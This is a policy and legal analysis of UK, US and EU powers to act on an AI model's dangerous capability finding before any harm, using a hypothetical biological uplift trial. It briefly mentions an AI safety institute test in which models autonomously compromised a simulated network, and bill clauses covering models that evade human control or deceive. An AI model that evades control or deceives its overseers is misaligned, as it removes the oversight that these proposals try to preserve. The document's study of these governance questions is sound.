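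Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, also proposed two new powers over AI, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). One would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. He said this would stop a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). However, ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had already contributed to the compromise of at least one relevant computer system, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. They could therefore have acted before a catastrophe, but not solely because a model was found to have a dangerous biological capability.

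His other proposal would have let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and require a company to suspend any that failed to conform. AISI could have used these powers when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services. The powers might have covered a model that could break into the electricity network, even before it attacked anything, but they would not have covered one that excelled only at virology.

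Peers tabled both proposals for Grand Committee, where the Lords do not hold votes and the government can in practice block an amendment. In September, ministers were separately exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announced that the government would also consider how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported, but left the details for later discussion.

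One government amendment would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's products. Under the amendment, published in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, a minister would need only to consider that using the product causes or "could" cause a risk to national security, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be abroad, and the minister could require the parties to keep the order secret. For example, a finding that a water company's AI assistant was able to sabotage its pumps could support such an order. But the risk must come from the provider's own use of the product, so ministers could not use this power to stop a member of the public from asking the same assistant about pathogens.

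In October the government tabled a further clause aimed at AI. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. She argues that the developer of a model used by an energy company could come within the bill as a "critical supplier", and objects that Parliament had little time to examine such a large change. The clause seems to depend on a model's role in essential services, so it would suit a dangerous cyber capability better than a biological one.

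### What AISI does with a finding

AISI, which the government set up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, has no statutory powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that AISI is not a regulator. It cannot demand a model, fine a company for withholding one, or forbid a release.

AISI gets access to models by agreement with their developers. The government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding. A developer can therefore decide which models to offer, how early to offer them and whether to remove their safeguards for testing. Companies do have reasons to cooperate. AISI has specialists and secure facilities that few private evaluators can match, and as part of government it can use sensitive information about threats.

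When AISI finds a problem, it normally tells the developer first, in private. In 2025, for example, its staff tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed its enforcement and trained its classifiers further. OpenAI decided what to change and when to release the product, and AISI could not have overruled it if they had disagreed about how serious a weakness was.

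AISI also publishes some of its results, leaving out material that is commercially sensitive or could help an attacker. Publication can embarrass a company into acting and alert hospitals and banks that might be attacked. It is less useful for biological threats, because the public can do little to protect itself and the most persuasive evidence may be too dangerous to publish.

The finding may have the most effect when AISI briefs ministers and security officials, who can call the developer's executives, warn other governments or consider one of the general powers described below. No statute requires AISI to alert ministers when a result passes a particular threshold, or ministers to respond.

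### The result of 1 December 2026

A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can safely practise attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

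The test overstates the danger in some ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its own "Critical" rating for cyber capability.

No legal consequence in the UK has become public. A "Critical" rating has no status in British law, AISI had no power to restrict either model, and OpenAI did not need British permission to keep selling them. The shutdown powers that Lord Clement-Jones proposed would not have applied, because the break-in was simulated and compromised no real system. His proposed powers for AISI might have applied, since the result is directly relevant to whether the models' capabilities put essential services at risk.

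Only four days passed between publication and 5 December, and officials may have acted in private. OpenAI may also have changed its safeguards after seeing the results. But if ministers had wanted to compel the company to act, they would have needed a general power.

### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

The broadest powers that ministers could use against a dangerous model are in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, which lets the government make emergency regulations before Parliament votes on them. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay.

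Under section 19, an emergency includes an event or situation that "threatens serious damage to human welfare" in the UK or one of its regions. It must involve, cause or be capable of causing one of several listed harms, such as loss of life, illness or disruption to health services. The definition also covers terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. An event or situation can qualify before anyone has been hurt, and it may be outside the UK.

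Section 21 sets three conditions for making regulations:

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is "about to occur";
- regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it;
- the need for them is urgent.

An uplift trial cannot show that an attack is imminent, but section 21 may not require that, because it applies the phrase "about to occur" to the emergency, not to the damage. The government could argue that a publicly available model that helps novices make a pathogen is already a "situation" that threatens loss of life. On that reading, the emergency is happening now, even if the first attack is a year away.

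A court might reject this argument as too broad. Many lawful things could contribute to mass death, including chemical plants and virology laboratories, and Parliament can hardly have meant each of them to count as a standing emergency. The government's argument would be stronger with evidence that someone intended to use the model. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. That makes the threat more credible, but it doesn't connect a particular group with a particular model.

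Whether the necessity and urgency conditions are met depends heavily on what the developer is doing. Emergency regulations would be hard to justify if it had cut off access to the model and was retraining it, and unnecessary if it agreed to every request ministers made. Ministers would have the strongest case if a company planned to publish the model's weights within days and refused to wait, because nobody can recall weights once they have been widely downloaded.

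Ministers may be reluctant to rely on the Act even then. They did not use Part 2 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about the virus too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the Act. Some legal scholars disagreed, and section 21 does not expressly contain such a rule. But the same argument could be raised against a government that received AISI's finding in June and waited until September to act.

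Once the conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They can prohibit specified activities and let officials seize property, with or without compensation. Ministers could order a company in London to switch off a model, tell British data centres to stop running it, or require internet providers to block the service. The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and the courts can strike them down. The regulations also cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.

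The powers are also short-lived. The government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they expire 30 days after the government makes them, but it can make new ones if the conditions are still met.

### Weapons end-use controls

The Export Control Order 2008 and the EU export rules that Great Britain kept after Brexit restrict exports that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Like the EU catch-all, these controls can apply to unlisted items before any attack. An exporter may need a licence if the government informs it of a possible link to biological weapons, or if it knows of or suspects one. Finding a dangerous capability does not by itself establish such a link.

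The export controls could apply if a company in London sent a model's weights to a suspicious laboratory overseas. They also cover technical assistance to people abroad in connection with such weapons. A chatbot's help in correcting a failed experiment might fit the category of technical assistance better than that of export, but no court has decided the point.

As in the EU, the controls would not restrict users in the UK or apply to a developer that provides its service from the United States. The Export Control Act 2002, under which ministers made the Order, also lets controls interfere with scientific communication and the publication of information only as far as necessary. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could rely on that limit, but ministers could reply that stopping a biological weapon makes the interference necessary under the Act.

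### The National Security and Investment Act 2021

Under this Act, ministers can examine and block acquisitions that may threaten national security. AI is one of the sectors in which buyers of certain large stakes must notify the government in advance. Ministers can impose an interim order while they investigate, and can make a final order to forbid the deal or attach conditions to it.

A dangerous capability could be a strong reason to block a sale, even if it has not caused any harm. But the Act applies only to acquisitions, either completed or in prospect. Training a model in-house and selling subscriptions to it is not an acquisition, so ministers could not use the Act just because a test revealed a dangerous capability.

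Acquisitions can include rights over software, algorithms and trade secrets as well as shares in a company. The government first blocked a deal under the Act in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could probably also stop a British developer from licensing the weights of a dangerous model.

The Act also applies to some assets abroad. Information held in California, for example, can qualify if its owner uses it to supply services to people in the UK. Ministers could therefore claim the power to review an American company's sale of its model to a foreign buyer, although they would struggle to enforce an order if neither company had people or property in Britain. In theory, even a business that buys access to a model acquires a right to use an asset, but reviewing thousands of such contracts one at a time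 would be an impractical way to control a chatbot.

### Prohibition notices under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974

A workplace inspector can stop a dangerous activity much faster than a minister can make emergency regulations. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, an inspector may issue a prohibition notice if they believe an activity involves, or will involve, "a risk of serious personal injury". The notice can take effect immediately, and it does not require an accident or a breach of the law. The company can appeal to an employment tribunal, but must obey in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends the notice.

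Section 3 of the Act requires an employer to run its business, as far as reasonably practicable, in a way that does not expose people other than its employees to risks to their health or safety. In 1993 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to the Science Museum in London, whose cooling system could have spread the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, because the possibility of danger was enough.

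An inspector could try to extend that reasoning to a developer whose model helps people make pathogens. The likely objection is that the danger comes from a criminal's later decision, not from how the developer runs its business. Courts have also required a real risk, not just a hypothetical one. A trial that clearly showed uplift from a model already on sale with weak safeguards would help meet that requirement, but mixed results like those from the 2025 trials might not.

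Nobody appears to have used a prohibition notice in this way. The Health and Safety Executive regulates laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, so its staff would understand the biology, but deciding whether the public may use an AI model would be far from their usual work. The Act covers activities in Great Britain, so an inspector might be able to stop staff in London from operating a model on servers elsewhere, but could not serve an effective notice on a team in San Francisco.

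| Power | What sets it off | Is capability enough? | What it could order | Model run on servers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | An emergency that threatens serious damage, with an urgent need for regulations | Arguably, if the model is or soon will be available | Almost anything, including a shutdown, for up to 30 days at a time | Could block access from the UK, but not easily switch the model off |
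| Export Control Order 2008 | Known, suspected or notified link to weapons | No | A licence for an export or for technical assistance | Generally no, if nothing leaves the UK |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | An acquisition that may put national security at risk | No, there must be an acquisition | Conditions on a deal, or a ban on it | Yes, if the asset has a UK connection, but hard to enforce |
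| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | An inspector's opinion that an activity risks serious injury | Arguably, if the risk is real | An immediate stop to the activity | Only for activities in Great Britain |

The government therefore has more legal means against a developer headquartered in London, such as Google DeepMind, than against its competitors in California. For a foreign model, ministers' strongest option would be to cut off British users and data centres. That might protect the UK from some domestic misuse, but determined users can often get round a block, and a pathogen made elsewhere could still reach Britain.

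### Voluntary testing or a statute

The government favours voluntary testing partly because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain wants to examine their models before release. A company may give AISI an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if it trusts the institute, but might offer only what the law requires if it expects a fine. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits AISI with keeping the UK in touch with the United States and China, but describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

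Voluntary testing has produced results. In October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. AISI published the OpenAI findings less than two months later. Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary", so ministers do not present voluntary testing as a permanent alternative to law. But his October message to developers was still a request: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

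Opponents of heavy regulation add that companies could delay their products in Britain or keep them out. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures suggest that regulation can delay or prevent releases, but Britain has delays even without a frontier AI law. The figures don't measure how many more delays a narrow duty to report dangerous findings would cause, and sending officials a confidential test result need not hold up a launch.

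Critics mainly argue that cooperation may fail when Britain needs it most. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. A developer that gets an alarming biology result a week before launch has a strong commercial reason not to involve AISI. The committee concludes that ministers accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts.

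A statute alone could not solve the problem of foreign servers, and the committee acknowledges that most leading developers are beyond the UK's jurisdiction. But Parliament could impose duties on companies that offer models to people in Britain, as the EU does for its own market, and many of these developers have British customers and offices they would not want to lose. They might still cooperate less with AISI than they do now. That risk is a better argument against making AISI an enforcement body than against a reporting duty, because Parliament could require developers to report while leaving penalties to another authority.

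## Proposed laws that would make capability a trigger

Several bills in the US Congress would apply before a dangerous AI model has hurt anyone. One House bill would require developers to report a finding of biological uplift within seven days, but would not let officials suspend the model. Another would give the Commerce Secretary that power, but would not require the developer to report the finding as an incident. Neither bill appears to have reached a vote by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

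### Moran's seven-day report

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his bill in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have seven days to write to the Commerce Secretary once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Despite the bill's title, much of that activity is not an incident in the ordinary sense. The categories are:

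- capabilities that could materially help people make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by giving uplift to those who could not otherwise do so at a dangerous scale, speed or level of sophistication;
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety;
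- behaviour suggesting that a model is evading human control;
- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success;
- near misses involving any of these;
- anything else the Secretary adds by regulation.

A test result that clearly showed biological uplift would trigger the duty. The bill excludes some behaviour that appears only in tests, such as certain attempts to evade control, but it makes no such exception for weapons capabilities. The model that Gupta and colleagues tested is a harder case, because it taught biology at expert level without giving material uplift. Its developer could point out that the bill requires uplift. Officials could reply that the bill covers capabilities that "could" materially enable weapons work, a lower standard than proof that they do. A company that has merely failed to rule out a capability, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus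 4, might not yet "reasonably believe" that the model has it.

A near miss counts if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. For example, if a customer got usable weapons advice from a model but gave up because he lacked the skill to follow it, the developer would have to report the incident. It would not have to report it under this category if its own filter had blocked the answer.

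The bill has no computing threshold. The Secretary would decide by regulation which models and developers it covers, giving particular weight to dangerous capabilities, so it could apply to a specialised genetics model that the state laws probably do not cover. An outside laboratory would not have to report its result, because only developers have that duty, but if it told the developer, the developer's seven days would normally start.

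A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary could demand its records and make it correct an incomplete report, but could not suspend the model under the bill. The bill also bars governments from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, with a large exception that lets agencies use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. If the Commerce Department sent the developer an is-informed letter after reading its report, the developer would object that this was regulation. The department would reply that it was prevention and would probably have the better argument, since the bill gives the exception priority.

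### Incidents without harm in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill-tracking site LegiScan lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

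The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses California's computing threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk. But three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no injury or damage: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model that could help make a pathogen might therefore have to be reported to law enforcement within a day, whereas under SB 53 the theft alone is not an incident.

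A finding of uplift alone fits none of the four categories. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that large developers would also have to report catastrophic risk from their models. The bill itself is narrower. It requires the Under Secretary to set up a confidential channel for such reports, but the only regular report it requires through that channel is a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. As in California, a trial of what the public could do with a model might not belong in that summary.

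At the largest companies, officials could learn of the finding sooner. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines an acceptable level as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if "emergent model capabilities" or other new information led it to conclude that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held.

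An uplift finding could trigger that seven-day report, but only if the verifier knew about it and thought it changed the balance of risks and benefits. The developer would have to hand over test results only on request. If the verifier found that poorly controlled risk had become imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

### Suspending a model under section 8

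Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under that wording, a risk could qualify even if an attack is still some way off. A strong biological uplift result from a model already on sale with weak safeguards could be enough, even if officials knew of nobody planning to misuse it. A court might not accept that reading, because "imminent" ordinarily suggests that the disaster itself is close.

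The finding would also have to meet the rest of the definition, which, like California's, requires very large-scale harm and excludes help that is already publicly available. The 2025 laboratory trial would be unlikely to meet that standard. An unreleased model available only to a few vetted staff would also be hard to suspend, unless the company was about to release it or could not keep it secure.

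The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decided in writing that the danger left no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could apply for a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the application. The order would lapse a week after the decision unless a final order replaced it, so a developer that applied at once would face a final order or see the suspension end by about day 37.

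At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. An order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once they were met.

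An order could be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access. For example, officials could block unverified customers from getting help with virology but leave the model available for writing code. The order would also cover modified versions and, by default, later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

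Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction based substantially on that risk. This might not prevent a repeat of the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because officials could cite the risk of foreign military-intelligence use instead.

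### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosures, external audits or incident reports. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, though a state might argue that its existing laws are exempt because the bar covers only "new" obligations. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over some violations. States could keep their general consumer laws, as long as these did not target AI developers.

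The bar covers reports of events that "bear on the potential" for a model to cause catastrophic harm. It would therefore probably stop New York from using its rulemaking power to require notice when a model crosses a biological threshold. The federal bill does not require that notice either, so a developer could have no duty to notify anyone.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. The FRONTIER Act would only partly fit that description, because it covers more incidents than the state laws do and adds a power to suspend a model. However, it offers nothing comparable to SB 53's protection for employees. The discussion draft that the bill came from did include whistleblower protections, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and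 colleagues, 2026).

### Testing, kill switches and bans

Other bills would make a model's planned release the trigger for government involvement, whatever the company's own tests showed. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and a duty to share new models with the government before they are released to the public. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reported in October that they and Senator Andy Kim had tried to force a vote on the bill. But sharing a model does not mean sharing what the company knows about it, so government testers could miss a capability that the developer had found.

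Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also require government testing before deployment but leave incident reports voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department for models above a computing threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

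Two bills deal with emergency shutdowns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", so an uplift finding would not be enough. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced systems to install an emergency control, regardless of what their tests found (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). In September, Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance the bill, but Senator Rand Paul objected.

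The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A finding that a model could help novices grow a virus would not by itself bring the model under that ban, because a model could do this without being anywhere near superintelligent.

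| Proposal | What sets it off | Is a bare uplift finding enough? | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A listed capability, behaviour, theft or near miss | Yes, if the uplift is material | Introduced in June |
| FRONTIER Act, incident reports | One of four kinds of incident | No | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Arguably, if people can use the model | In House committee |
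| Schatz–Warner bill | Planned release of a new model | Not needed | Sponsors tried to force a vote |
| Secure AI Development Act | Planned deployment of an advanced model | Not needed | Introduced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident, for a shutdown order | No | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developing an advanced system | Not needed | Blocked in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | No | Unveiled in September |

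None of these bills had become law by early December. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for legislation before the November elections was already "essentially shut" in mid-September.

### The case for acting before an incident

Warner draws on his experience overseeing the intelligence agencies. In remarks prepared for the Senate and quoted by Axios, he says the worst national security failures often come when officials "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis".

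His argument is most persuasive for irreversible harms. The Commerce Department can lift a suspension after a month, but nobody can recall a contagious virus or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. With an incident trigger, officials could act only after such a harm had occurred.

Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending a model for 45 days would cost its developer and customers $2 billion, and that a successful attack would cause $1 trillion in damage. The suspension would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is small, which is why a capability trigger appeals to people worried about pandemics. But the same calculation could justify stopping almost any model on slight suspicion if the imagined disaster were large enough, so supporters also need a rule about how much evidence officials must have.

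### Uncertain tests and the standard of proof

Critics doubt that the evidence will be good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods and other groundwork "that do not yet exist". The conflicting results of recent uplift trials support the objection.

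Lawmakers can require stronger evidence for actions with more serious consequences. A mistaken report takes up some of a company's staff time and may send officials looking for a danger that isn't there, while a mistaken suspension could cost billions of dollars and take a useful tool away from hospitals. Moran's standard of reasonable belief seems about right for a report, because officials can ask for more tests before doing anything else.

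Section 8 is less satisfactory on this point because it does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules define the phrase as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that something has occurred. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could suspend a model on about as much evidence as Moran would require for a report. That might be acceptable for a 45-day emergency order, but for a final order, which the Secretary can keep renewing, Congress could require proof that the danger more likely than not meets the statutory definition.

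The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published relevant test methods, so a Secretary who published none would avoid the requirement. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publishing methods and still let officials update them. A deadline would not require putting detailed technical standards in the statute. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because it leaves those standards out of the statute, where they might soon be out of date.

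### Whether developers would test less

A company that fears an order may prefer not to know what its model can do. In 2012, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that, for ordinary products, compulsory disclosure can lead firms to gather less information about risks, because firms have more to lose by looking for risks if they must disclose bad results.

One answer is to protect those who report. In the US, pilots can send safety reports to a confidential NASA system, and the aviation regulator generally may not use those reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. Moran's limits on the use of reports follow a similar idea. They would reassure a developer worried about fines or lawsuits, but would do much less to reassure one worried about losing its product, because officials could still act on the danger.

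Congress would also have to make testing compulsory, because it should not promise to ignore the danger. The FRONTIER Act partly requires such testing, since large developers would have to assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers would have no such duty, even though section 8 would apply to them, so they would have the most to gain from not looking for such capabilities. Government testing, as in the Schatz–Warner bill, would reduce that gain, because officials might find the capability anyway. The groups that signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation want mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before both internal use and release.

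### Discretion, time limits and the courts

Any power to suspend a model because of what might happen could also be used for political purposes. The Center for American Progress fears the current secret reviews could be used this way, and some commentators suspected that the June order was. Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill was broader. Bolt (2026), who agreed with him, reports in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* that Paul cited risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. Those concerns are a reason for caution about permanent rules, but a weaker reason to oppose a temporary order that expires unless officials can justify it again.

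The FRONTIER Act would improve on the June procedure in several ways. Lutnick's letter set no end date, whereas a section 8 order would expire and have to describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish redacted final orders. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

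The provisional order is the weak point because, apart from constitutional claims, no court could review it until the Secretary had issued a final order, and the Secretary would not have to publish it. The June order lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length could end before any judge decided whether the evidence supported it, and possibly before the department finished its own hearing. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order over the same conduct without materially different facts, which would at least prevent a series of short suspensions on one pretext.

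*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would carry it out. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in a single definition, lets the Commerce Secretary fill it without Senate confirmation, and appropriates no money. The Secretary must consult this official before making a finding but may ignore the advice, and may also choose the officer who hears the developer's case.

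Congress could fix much of this without slowing emergency orders. A temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar limit, the Secretary could suspend a model immediately but would need a judge's approval to keep it suspended for more than two weeks. The judge could examine the biological evidence in private, with help from an independent expert.

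## One biological finding followed through the three systems

An invented case shows how the rules work together. An American company with more than $500 million in revenue has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its staff already use the model, and the company plans to release it in the United States, the EU and the UK on Monday 22 February 2027. The company has signed the EU's code of practice.

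On Monday 11 January, six weeks before the launch, the company finishes a trial with 60 novices. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the model, with its refusals switched off. The task was a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for one step in making a virus. Of the 30 people with the model, 18 completed it, compared with 6 of the 30 without it. The company knows of no misuse.

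### What the trial does and does not establish

The success rates were 60% with the model and 20% without it, a difference of 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 63. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in only about one such trial in 300, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain. At the low end of the interval, the model helps about one more novice in six succeed, and at the high end, nearly two in three.

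These figures assume that the company ran the trial well. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists signs of a sound evaluation, including a large enough sample, adequate statistical power and graders who don't know which group they are marking. If the company measured ten outcomes and picked the most striking, the one-in-300 figure would mean little.

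Even a well-run trial of one step would not show how much the model helps someone make a weapon. If the whole job took five independent steps, each as hard as this one, and the model helped equally with all five, a novice's chance of finishing would rise from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 13, a 243-fold increase. If the model helped only with the step tested, the chance would triple. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the AI group did better at most intermediate steps but no better at completing the core tasks, so the company should not assume the larger figure.

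The result also describes the model without its refusals, a version customers will not get. But it is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, and it weakens one defence under the state laws. The company could hardly argue that the help was already available online, because the comparison group had the internet and mostly failed. It also couldn't point to a rival chatbot that helps just as much, because help from another foundation model doesn't count.

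### What falls due, and who could stop the launch

The dates below assume that the company sent California its last summary of internal-use risk on 31 December.

| Date | Duty or power | Recipient or authority | Legal basis | Compulsory? | Could it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already due | Notice that training passed the computing threshold | AI Office | AI Act, Article 52 | Yes | Only through the Commission's powers below |
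| Since 1 January | Company disclosure statement | New York and Illinois agencies | RAISE Act; SB 315 | Yes | Not because of the finding |
| From 11 January | Apply the safeguards its own framework promises | None | SB 53; RAISE Act | Yes | No; attorneys general can seek penalties |
| From 11 January | Continue development and use only if the risk is acceptable | None | EU Code, Measure 4.2 | Promised by signing | The company must stop itself |
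| No deadline | Share the result with US testers | CAISI | Testing agreement, if any | Only if the agreement requires it | No |
| No deadline | Share the result with UK testers | AISI | Voluntary cooperation | No | No |
| Clock never starts | Critical safety incident report | California, New York and Illinois authorities | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | Not triggered | No |
| Clock never starts | Serious incident report | AI Office | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Not triggered | Only through the Commission's powers below |
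| 8 February at the latest | Confirm the safety framework, then send it within five business days | AI Office | EU Code, Measures 1.1 and 1.4 | Promised by signing | Only through the Commission's powers below |
| 22 February | Transparency report | The public | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | Yes | No |
| 22 February, or 15 March with an interim report first | Model Report | AI Office | EU Code, Measure 7.7 | Promised by signing | Only through the Commission's powers below |
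| About 31 March | Summary of internal-use risk | California, New York and Illinois agencies | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | Yes | No |
| Any time | Request for information, evaluation, or request to mitigate or withdraw | European Commission | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, once requested | Yes after launch; disputed before |
| Any time | Interim measures | European Commission | Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Yes, once ordered | Yes, if urgent and a breach is apparent |
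| Any time | Export licence requirement | BIS | Export Administration Regulations, section 744.4(b) | Yes, once imposed | Possibly for foreign users, not for Americans at home |
| Any time | Emergency regulations | UK ministers | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Yes, once made | Arguably, within the UK |
| Any time | Prohibition notice | UK workplace inspector | Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 22 | Yes, once served | Only for work in Great Britain; untested |

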